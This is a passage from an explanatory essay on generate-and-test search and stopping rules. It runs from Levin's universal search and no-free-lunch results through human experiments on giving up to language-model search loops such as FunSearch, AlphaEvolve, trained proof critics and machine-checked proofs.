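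A related problem has been solved. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP that use only addition and multiplication, and researchers had regarded the question as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. A proof that P and NP differ has to cover much more, because an algorithm for satisfiability can do anything a computer can do.

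On 3 December Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. A month earlier, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had admitted that his forecasts could be wrong. In 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding the proofs itself.

Most theorists believe that P and NP differ. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two of the reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without success, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Neither reason is a proof, and the failed attempts were also one of the grounds for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

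### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin described a procedure that finds solutions almost as fast as the best possible program, as long as it has a fast and exact critic. The procedure runs all possible programs in turn, giving shorter ones more time, and treats their outputs as candidate solutions.

It works in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of length L, up to k bits, for 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps, and that allowance includes checking the output. Because the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, a phase takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. If some program of length L can produce a solution and have it checked in t steps, the search will succeed by the first phase in which the program's allowance reaches t. Adding up the phases gives a bound of

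4 × 2ᴸ × t steps,

apart from the overhead of switching between programs.

The factor 2ᴸ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so if P equals NP, Levin's search already finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever there is one. In practice the factor is enormous. If a program of only 100 bits solves a problem in one second, the search could take 5 × 10³⁰ seconds, or about 1.6 × 10²³ years.

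The search also depends heavily on its critic. If the critic accepts some wrong outputs, the search will usually find a short program that produces one before it finds a longer program that solves the problem. A slow critic is nearly as bad, because it has to check the outputs of a vast number of useless programs. The search never ends if there is no solution.

### No free lunch

Levin's search is as good as any program on every problem, up to a constant factor. David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) seems to contradict this by showing that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

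To see why, suppose three boxes each contain a score of 0 or 1, and all eight ways of filling them are equally likely. If a solver opens the first box and finds a 1, four fillings remain. Two of these have a 1 in the second box and two have a 1 in the third, so the solver has no reason to prefer either box. The same is true if the first box contains a 0. This reasoning applies to any number of boxes and scores, so a method that moves towards high scores does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

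The theorem assumes that there are finitely many candidates and scores, and that every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely. It also assumes that the solver learns about the problem only by scoring candidates. Performance is measured by the scores the solver has found after trying a given number of different candidates, ignoring repeated candidates and thinking time.

Newell and Simon had made the same point informally in their remark about solutions scattered at random. The theorem averages over worlds in which knowing a candidate's score doesn't help predict its neighbours' scores.

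Satisfiability breaks two of these assumptions. The solver can read the formula, so it knows which of a clause's eight settings to skip. The possible problems are also far from equally likely. A formula with 20 variables and 90 clauses takes about 1,600 bits to write down, but a typical way of marking each of the 1,048,576 assignments right or wrong takes about a million bits, so formulas of this size cover only a tiny fraction of the possible markings. The theorem shows that a search method needs structure to exploit, but it gives no reason to think that real problems lack it.

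### When checking is the harder part

Proving that no solution exists can be much harder than checking a proposed solution. Suppose the host adds a fifth condition, that Bob comes only if Carol does. Both lists that worked before now fail. The host could prove that no list works by checking all eight, but there is a shorter proof. Ann comes only if Bob does, Bob only if Carol does, and Carol only if Ann does, so either all three come or none do, and the first two conditions rule out both. It is also unknown whether every impossible set of conditions has a proof of impossibility of polynomial length. If some do not, P and NP must differ.

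In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² were all the same colour. They found a colouring for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, which a computer can check almost instantly. Their proof that no colouring works for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 took up 200 terabytes.

In chess, anyone who knows the rules can propose a move in seconds, but to confirm that a move forces checkmate in three, a player has to find an answer to every defence. If the opponent always has 30 replies, there are 900 sequences of replies to answer. Showing that a move is the best in an ordinary position can require following the game to its end. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without assuming that P differs from NP, that no polynomial-time procedure can always decide whether a player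 can force a win in chess on boards of any size. The result also applies to checking a proposed move, because the critic has to decide who wins from the position after it.

Long-term policies are hard to check because evidence of their effects is limited and slow to arrive. A minister can propose free preschool in an afternoon, but its effect on adult earnings takes decades to appear, however fast the computers used to analyse it. In the 1960s, researchers in Michigan randomly assigned 123 children from poor families to a preschool programme or a comparison group, and they were still measuring the effects when the children had reached 40. Even then, the result came from one town, and schools and jobs had changed since the study began.

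### Worst cases and ordinary problems

P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis concern the hardest inputs as problems grow without limit. The formulas people want to solve are often much easier. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow writes that good tools can now often solve, or nearly solve, practical cases of NP-complete problems, so proving a problem NP-complete is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. Many satisfiability solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. When such a solver reaches a dead end, it works out which of its choices caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Fortnow expects no version of the new subexponential algorithm to beat this method in practice.

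Difficulty also varies among random formulas. In the early 1990s, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that random 3-SAT formulas were hardest for their solver at about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which about half of the formulas have a solution. With far fewer clauses, almost any search soon finds a solution, and with far more, it soon runs into contradictions.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code is useless if an attacker can break most of its keys. A proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that such problems exist, since the hard cases might be rare. A problem of fixed size can also be difficult for a person whatever the answer to P versus NP. An ordinary sudoku has 81 squares, and a computer solves it in a fraction of a second. A person may spend an hour solving it and then check the finished grid in a minute or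 two.

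## When the loop can stop

A person solving a sudoku knows that it has a solution and that there are only finitely many ways to fill the grid. In many searches, neither fact is known. Generate-and-test with an accurate critic is certain to succeed if a solution exists, the generator reaches every candidate after a finite number of steps, and the critic finishes every check.

Suppose the task is to find two positive whole numbers, a and b, for which a² = 2b² + 1. A generator that keeps a at 1 and tries every value of b will never get to a = 2, so it will run for ever even though there is a solution. If it lists the pairs in order of a + b instead, starting with (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), it eventually reaches every pair. The ninth pair is (3, 2), which works because 9 = 2 × 4 + 1.

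A critic that never finishes can also block the search. If the candidates are programs and the critic runs each one to check its output, a single program in an endless loop prevents the rest from being tested. Levin's universal search avoids this by running each program for a limited number of steps and returning to it later for more steps.

A generator that picks at random with a fixed success rate above zero will eventually succeed with probability 1. This may not hold if the success rate falls during the search. If the chances of success at successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all searches never succeed. A solution-critic loop could behave like this if the feedback led the generator away from the solution.

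A search for positive whole numbers a and b that satisfy a² = 2b² never ends, because no such pair exists. Testing a million pairs doesn't prove this, because infinitely many remain untested. The proof comes from outside the loop. The prime factor 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b², so the two can't be equal.

### Questions that a search can only confirm

The formulas that the Logic Theorist worked on are decidable, because a program can try every combination of true and false for the variables and report whether the formula always holds. First-order logic adds the phrases "for every" and "there is", which let it describe infinitely many objects. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order formula, meaning one that holds in all circumstances, has a finite proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find it. In 1936 Alonzo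 Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. A search for a proof can therefore confirm that a formula is valid, but it may run for ever if the formula is not.

One might try to get round this by running a second search, for a counterexample, in turns with the first. This would always work if every invalid formula had a finite counterexample, but some have none. Take three statements about a group of people:

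- Nobody is taller than themselves.
- If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C.
- For every person there is somebody taller.

The statements do not contradict each other, but only an infinite group can satisfy all three. A program that looks for a contradiction, or for a finite group that fits, will therefore never find one. A person can see the answer here, and a better program could find it, but Church and Turing's result means every program will fail on some formulas.

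There is no general way to calculate a safe time limit either. If a program could calculate an upper limit on the length of a formula's shortest proof, it could search up to that length and, if it found no proof, report that none exists. That would be the decision procedure that Church and Turing ruled out. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that there is also no procedure that can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

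### Showing that nothing is left

Even a finite search can lack a clear end if the generator repeats itself. A program that draws solutions to the eight queens puzzle at random, all equally likely, needs about 470 draws on average to produce all 92. Nothing in the draws shows that the last new solution has appeared, and a long run of repeats cannot rule out a solution that the generator seldom or never produces. Similarly, 3,000 independent failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%, but they don't show that it is zero.

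The backtracking program skips only boards that must fail, so its list of solutions is complete once it has tried the first queen in all eight rows. Any search for all the solutions needs a similar guarantee that its generator skips only candidates that must fail.

When the task is to find the best solution, a proof that no other candidate is better is sometimes much shorter than a search through all of them. For example, no more than eight queens can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other, because a ninth would have to share a row with another. Someone looking for the largest such arrangement can therefore stop after finding one with eight queens.

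### Good enough

Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option, because they have neither the information nor the time. They take the first one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Their standard for good enough, called the aspiration level, rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Suppose a woman is selling her house. She gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and each week costs her $2,000. If she accepts the first offer above $250,000, on average she waits two weeks and keeps $271,000 after costs. If she holds out for $290,000, on average she waits ten weeks and keeps $275,000. Her best minimum is $280,000. One offer in five beats it, by $10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting another week is $2,000, which equals the cost of that week.

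A seller who knew all this could calculate her aspiration level in advance, and satisficing would give her the best possible result. Simon's seller does not know the range of offers. If she starts by asking for $310,000, she will wait for ever unless she lowers her price, so an adjustable aspiration level also prevents an endless search. Adjusting the level works only when some solutions are better than others, which rules out problems like opening a safe, where a combination either works or does not.

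### Weitzman's two projects

The house seller's offers all come from the same source. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out what to do when the options differ. In his example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies for making the same product, but will use only one.

| Project | Cost | Possible savings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 100 or 55, equally likely |
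| Omega | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |

The company should start with omega, even though developing alpha alone brings a higher expected net return, 62.5 compared with 28 for omega, ignoring interest.

Weitzman gives each project a reservation price, z. If the company already had a saving of z, it would gain nothing on average by developing the project as well. This is because the project's cost equals the average amount by which its result exceeds z, counting the excess as zero when the result is below z. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70.

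The rule is to develop the project with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining project. If the company starts with omega and it succeeds, the company has 240 and can skip alpha. If it starts with alpha, omega is still worth trying whether alpha returns 100 or 55, so the company always pays for both. Starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, which raises the expected return from 75 to 78. Weitzman's own figures, which include interest and the time each project takes, are 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

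Alpha's poorer outcome does not affect its reservation price, because the reason to try a project early is the chance that it will end the search. The price would still be 70 if that outcome were 0 instead of 55. The acceptance level falls as the search goes on, because the searcher tries the most promising options first. When every success is worth the same, the rule reduces to Simon and Kadane's, which orders options by probability divided by cost.

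Weitzman assumed that the searcher knows the odds for each option, that the results are independent, and that nobody can take an option without examining it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped the last assumption, which amounts to letting a solver accept an unchecked candidate. In one of her examples, a student has places at two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. Under Weitzman's rule, he visits A first, for an expected return of about 2.56. But if he visits B first and finds that it is worth 0, he can accept A without a visit, which raises the expected return to about 2.63. With more schools, the best order can depend on what he finds at the first.

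### Stopping with a critic that makes mistakes

These rules also assume that a check reveals a candidate's true value. If the critic sometimes passes wrong candidates, even a search for something that doesn't exist will usually stop at a wrong answer. A critic with an independent 2% chance of passing each wrong candidate has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 50.

If the generator adapts to the critic's scores, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong can also grow as the loop runs, because the generator produces more of whatever scores well, including wrong candidates that the critic overrates. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, from October 2026, offers a stopping rule for such loops. The rule requires a log of earlier runs in which somebody has established which candidates were correct.

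The rule bets on whether each new candidate is correct. It groups the candidate's recent scores with those of wrong candidates from the same round of the logged runs. A betting formula divides a stake of 1 among the group, with more on the entries that look correct. The payout is the new candidate's share of the stake multiplied by the size of the group. If the new candidate is also wrong, only chance distinguishes it from the others, so the payout averages at most 1. At most one wrong candidate in 500 can therefore have a payout of 500 or more.

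In a run of 50 rounds with an error target of 10%, the basic version requires a payout of 500 to accept a candidate. Each round then adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a false acceptance, so the risk over the whole run is at most 10%, however the generator uses the feedback. The payout cannot exceed the size of the group, so with 100 logged runs no candidate could reach 500. The full method uses a second set of logged runs to work out how far it can lower the threshold without exceeding the error target.

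If the loop stops at the first acceptance, the method guarantees that the probability of ending a run with a wrong candidate is no higher than the target. Runs that accept nothing count as free of error, so the error rate among accepted candidates can be higher than the target. For example, if only one run in five accepted a candidate and half of those candidates were wrong, the method would still meet a 10% target. The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so it no longer applies if someone changes the generator, the critic or the kind of task.

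The paper tests the method on an artificial problem. A generator moves around a plane with ten marked points, one of which is the hidden target. At first the critic's score includes a bonus for the target, but over 50 rounds the bonus shifts to a neighbouring point, so high scores become steadily less reliable. With a target error of 10%, the average error was 8.2%. A simpler way of lowering the threshold gave 8.5%, so at this level most of the benefit came from adjusting the threshold at all.

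A second test used protein design. Two generators proposed structures to support a fixed fragment of a protein. In each of 30 rounds, four of the eight new candidates built on the previous winner. A fast prediction program acted as the critic, and a slower one, AlphaFold 3, determined which designs counted as correct. Errors rose with the target, as they should, and accepting up to ten designs per run instead of one did not raise them substantially. But AlphaFold 3 is also a predictor, so the test does not show how many of the designs would work in a laboratory. Building the log also took a lot of computation, because AlphaFold 3 had to evaluate 9,000 designs for each generator.

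### When people give up

A person who suspects that a problem has no solution must decide how long to keep trying. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, each attempt at a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success, and a solution is worth the effort of 20 attempts. Each failure makes it less likely that the problem is solvable, and after five failures another attempt is no longer worthwhile. If the initial chance that the problem is solvable were 80%, it would be worth making up to twelve attempts.

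*Giving up problem solving* (Payne and Duggan, 2011) reports three experiments with water-jar problems, in which people try to measure out an amount of water by pouring it between jars of different sizes. The problems had no solution, but participants had been told accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable. They persisted longer when that probability was higher, as they should according to the calculation. They also persisted longer when a problem had more possible positions. This is partly reasonable, because a failed search through a large space is weaker evidence that there is no solution, but finding a solution in a large space also takes more work.

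People do not always quit the right problems. In an experiment reported in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, students had limited time for three learning tasks. The students were slightly more likely to quit one task that had a solution (60% of them did) than the task that had none (54%).

Searching one's memory has no obvious end either. Harbison, Dougherty and colleagues (2009), in *On the lawfulness of the decision to terminate memory search*, let people recall words for as long as they liked and say when they had finished. The more words people recalled, the longer they searched in total, but the sooner they gave up after the last word. The researchers tried four stopping rules in a standard model of memory, and only the rule of stopping after a certain total number of failed attempts fitted the results. Someone who recalls many words has used up most of these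 failures by the last word, so few remain after it.

Davelaar, Harbison and colleagues (2012), in *Rational Search of Associative Memory*, proposed instead that people stop when the benefit of another word no longer justifies further searching. They tested this on 43 people, who studied lists of 5 to 11 words. At first, people earned 100 points for each correct word and lost 100 for each wrong word and each second of searching. Then one group began earning 150 points per word and losing 50 per second, while the other began earning 50 per word and losing 150 per second. The group with the worse terms stopped sooner, but the group with the better terms did not search any longer than before.

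On the original terms, another second of searching is worthwhile only if it produces at least one word on average. On the better terms, one word every three seconds is enough, so people should have searched longer. Davelaar and his colleagues suggest that people change their behaviour only when they are losing. On the worse terms, a person would have to recall three words a second to break even. The group on those terms averaged −161 points, although they could have stopped each search immediately and lost almost nothing.

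People who can switch between tasks do somewhat better. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, had participants make words from two sets of letters, switching between them freely. Participants spent more time on the set that allowed more words, but after their last word they waited longer before leaving the poorer set. This may be reasonable, because players find words less often in a poor set, so ten seconds without a word is weaker evidence that they have run out.

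Confidence also affects when people stop. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 44 students puzzles such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (apple). They rated their confidence after three seconds and then every fifteen seconds. Their confidence rose while they worked on a puzzle, but they were still least confident in their slowest answers. Among the half who could answer "don't know", first ratings on moderately quick puzzles averaged 33%, and the students kept thinking. On their slowest puzzles, they submitted answers with the same average confidence. A second experiment, with 40 students and misleading problems, found the same general pattern.

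Ackerman interprets this as a compromise, in which people lower their standards as time passes. It may also be a sensible response to poorer prospects. Someone who is 33% confident after three seconds still has many ideas to try, while after a minute the best ideas have probably failed. Weitzman's acceptance level falls for the same reason. We can't distinguish the two explanations from the ratings alone, because the ratings don't measure how much people expected to gain by continuing.

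A solver whose only stopping rule is a fixed confidence target would never stop working on a problem that was too hard. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, proposes that people have three stopping rules: a standard for submitting an answer, which falls with time; a time limit; and a constant level of confidence below which they give up. In one of her experiments, 191 people answered multiple-choice word analogies, rated their confidence, and then submitted or withdrew each answer. One group gained two pence for a correct submission and lost two for a wrong one, so submitting paid only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be correct. The answers this group withdrew were correct 48% of the time, so withdrawing them made little difference to their earnings. They recognised doubtful answers well but were slow to give up on them, taking 19.7 seconds on average compared with 13.3 for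 the answers they submitted.

Another group of 63 started with 60 pence, lost four pence for each wrong answer they submitted and earned nothing for correct ones. The best policy was to withdraw every answer as quickly as possible, but only one person did. On average the group withdrew 23% of its answers and kept about 30 pence. Some participants may have wanted to solve the analogies for their own sake, or felt that the researcher was paying them to answer.

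## Loops built from language models

Most early programs had a generator that suited only one kind of problem. DENDRAL's, for example, could only list molecules. A language model can propose a candidate solution for almost any task described in words, such as writing a program, proving a theorem or planning a trip. Its candidates are usually plausible because it learned from text that people wrote. There are about 10⁹⁹ strings of 50 keyboard characters, and hardly any are working lines of code, but a good language model writes a working line on most attempts.

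DENDRAL's generator was guaranteed to produce every structure that met its constraints, and only those. A language model offers no such guarantee. It may repeat itself, never reach the right candidate, or write a proof with a false step, so much more depends on the critic.

### FunSearch

In the card game Set, each card has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection of cards with no set in it has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same problem for cards with n features. They call a collection with no set in it a cap set, and know the largest possible size only up to n = 6.

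*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found a record cap set for n = 8. FunSearch proposes a short function that gives every card a priority, rather than proposing a collection of cards directly. A fixed program written by the researchers then repeatedly adds the highest-priority card that doesn't complete a set. This is test incorporation by hand, as in the eight queens puzzle: every collection the program builds is a valid cap set, so the critic only has to count the cards.

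The loop works as follows.

1. A database stores the functions that have run successfully, with their scores. It keeps them in separate populations, called islands.
2. The system picks an island and then two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It builds a prompt from the two functions, with the worse one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the heading of a version 2 with nothing below it.
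4. The language model writes version 2.
5. An evaluator runs the new function. If the function crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output, the evaluator discards it. Otherwise, the function goes into the database with its score.
6. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top function from one of the others.

A single population could get stuck at a local optimum, as hill climbing can. Separate populations, or islands, can search different regions, and the restarts move effort to the regions with better solutions.

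FunSearch needed about a million proposals to get its results. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and its best function selected 512 of them, compared with the previous record of 496. People could also read the function and learn from it. In a related search, for a number that measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with n, FunSearch first raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the twelve positions fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any one group by one place left the collection unchanged. They restricted the search to collections with this kind of symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best upper bound they cite is 2.756, so the exact value is still unknown.

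### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines. The model receives earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and replies with edits that each give a passage to find and its replacement. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally contributes better ideas. New programs go through easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to longer tests, which can take about 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while FunSearch used millions.

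AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers, by improving a program that searches for such methods numerically. A numerical search can produce a method that is very nearly right but not exact. To avoid accepting one, the evaluator rounded every entry in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method.

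On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and a way of dividing up calculations that cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. The researchers tested both on data that the loop had not used, which guards against choosing one that did well only by chance.

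Other experiments removed parts of the system. In one, the model received the same initial program every time, instead of its best earlier ones, and did worse with the same amount of computing on both problems tested. Building on scored candidates therefore helped more than making many attempts alone.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often realised what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. This supports Polanyi's side of the argument over Meno's puzzle, because the experts had to work out the test while they were already searching.

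*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) changed the method more deeply. AlphaEvolve changes only the prompts during a search, but their system also keeps training the language model on the problem it is trying to solve, using the scores of its own attempts. With an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, the system improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers and wrote faster code for graphics chips than people had.

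### Self-criticism

Most tasks have no scoring program. A language model can comment on any answer, including its own, so an obvious idea is to use it as the critic too. By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from having a model review and revise its own work.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains arose because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and that of the stronger GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%.

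Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found the same weakness in planning. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 block-stacking puzzles in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* One copy wrote a plan, another checked it, and the first could revise up to 15 times. Together they produced 55 correct plans. When an exact checker replaced the second copy, the first produced 88. As a critic, GPT-4 approved 54 of 55 correct plans but also 38 of 45 wrong ones. Its approval was therefore weak evidence that a plan was correct, multiplying the odds by less than 1.2.

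A follow-up by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, varied the feedback from an exact checker. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, without saying why, kept most of the benefit. For the models of the time, then, the loop helped mainly because they got more attempts and a reliable checker identified the correct answers.

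Kambhampati and his colleagues designed a loop called LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, and external critics each check one aspect of it, such as whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within its budget. A controller puts the errors they report into a new prompt, and the loop ends when every critic accepts the plan. The language model can also help write the critics' rules, but a person has to check them. If the critics are exact, any plan they all accept is correct according to those rules, but the loop finds such a plan only if the language model proposes one.

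The group also claimed that language models cannot plan by themselves, but that claim has held up less well than the design. In 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of a set of ordinary block puzzles, but only 52.8% when the same puzzles used meaningless names for the actions.

### Trained critics

Writing a critic by hand works for block puzzles, but a proof in ordinary English is harder to check. Comparing its last line with a known answer doesn't help, because the question usually states the conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to criticise such proofs. Experts scored a collection of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (flawed), and the researchers trained the model to give the same scores and list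 the faults.

The critic could still give the right score while inventing the faults. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and used its judgements in the critic's training. The quality of the critic's reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The generator then learned to write proofs that the critic scored highly, and to assess its own proofs honestly. In its most thorough mode, the system keeps 64 proofs of a problem, checks each 64 times, revises the best, and repeats this until a proof passes every check, up to 16 times. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

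OSVerify, the referee that proposes errors and then validates them, handles a similar task. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* starts from the observation that confirming an error is easier than finding one. One component of OSVerify splits a solution in two, splits the halves again, and looks for errors in the whole and in every piece. The other classifies suspected errors one at a time as imaginary, minor or fatal. OSVerify repeats this classification to estimate the probability that each error is fatal, and rejects the solution if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

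In the tests, the critics could reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. The table shows the share of wrong solutions they caught on three sets of mathematical problems, using gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model.

| Critic | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
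| OSVerify with further training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every candidate. The last column covers problems from current mathematical research. If one in 100 candidate solutions to these problems were correct, an expert would have to read about 68 accepted candidates for each correct one after filtering by vote, and about 40 after filtering with the trained version of OSVerify. These figures are rough because FirstProof-Eval contains only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit allows only one false rejection. The study also does not address how to choose the threshold in advance.

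A critic's design can matter more than the strength of the model it runs on. OSVerify, for example, has caught errors that other AI reviewers missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Three strong models found nothing wrong with a draft in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify, running on an older model, found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs.

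The same notes compare two ways of organising the search for a proof. In a system called Rethlas, one agent writes a complete proof and a fresh agent, which sees only the finished text, referees it, and they repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. On one problem in combinatorics, three runs of Rethlas all failed. Its successor, Danus, splits the work into small facts, checks each separately and stores those that pass, so that several agents can build on them. Danus solved the same problem in about five days, after accepting 3,157 facts, of which the final proof used 499. An accepted fact is like one of the watchmaker Hora's finished units, because later failures do not destroy it. A false fact may also pass, however, and everything built on it is then unsound. Danus records which facts depend on which, so it can withdraw a false fact along with everything that depends on it.

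### Fermat's Last Theorem

False facts are much less of a worry if the proof is written in Lean, because a small program checks every step exactly. But the generator's task is harder, because it has to spell out everything that a human proof leaves to the reader.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians expected translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to take years. Dozens of agents running a Claude model did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher about what to do next. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, used 29,500 of them and wrote 13 million lines. They produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of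 text), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem.

Earlier attempts had failed, although they used the same critic. The agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The difference was a platform called Prove2Me, which maps the theorems and their dependencies. An agent uses the map to choose a theorem to prove, and can search plain-language descriptions to see whether somebody has already proved what it needs. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, which makes checking faster.

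Progress was quick after that. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the time for these newer models as 30 hours.

The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover the main ideas. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. That seems right, because the run shows that a loop with an exact critic can keep working across tens of thousands of steps when people have already found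 the main ideas.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. More complicated problems can go wrong at this step. When OpenAI released a machine-checked result about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

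Exact critics also require candidates to be in exactly the right form. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, tested models on 100 tasks in which a program checks their evidence, sometimes by questioning them. In one kind of task, the model has to convince the checker that two networks differ by more than the names of their points. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair, so the checker secretly picks one of the networks, renames its points at random and asks the model which one it was. If the networks are the same apart from the names, the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is about one in eight million.

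GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models, passed about 62 of the 100 tasks, including about 21 of the 40 that involved this sort of questioning. In one run it failed 16 of those 40, and seven of the failures involved practical errors, such as breaking the rules for messages or mishandling its tools. In eight tasks it found the right method but still failed.

### Tasks without a quick critic

AlphaEvolve's developers excluded tasks that need manual experiments, because the loop has to score thousands of candidates automatically. The same requirement rules out many important tasks, such as devising a business strategy, writing a history book or designing a school reform, because nothing can check the results quickly, the way a program can check a proof in Lean.

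Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the progress of its abilities does. Generate-and-test gives one reason to expect a gap between the two kinds of task. Developers can use a quick and accurate critic to select answers, guide a search and, as the next part explains, train the generator, but they lose all three uses on tasks that have no such critic.

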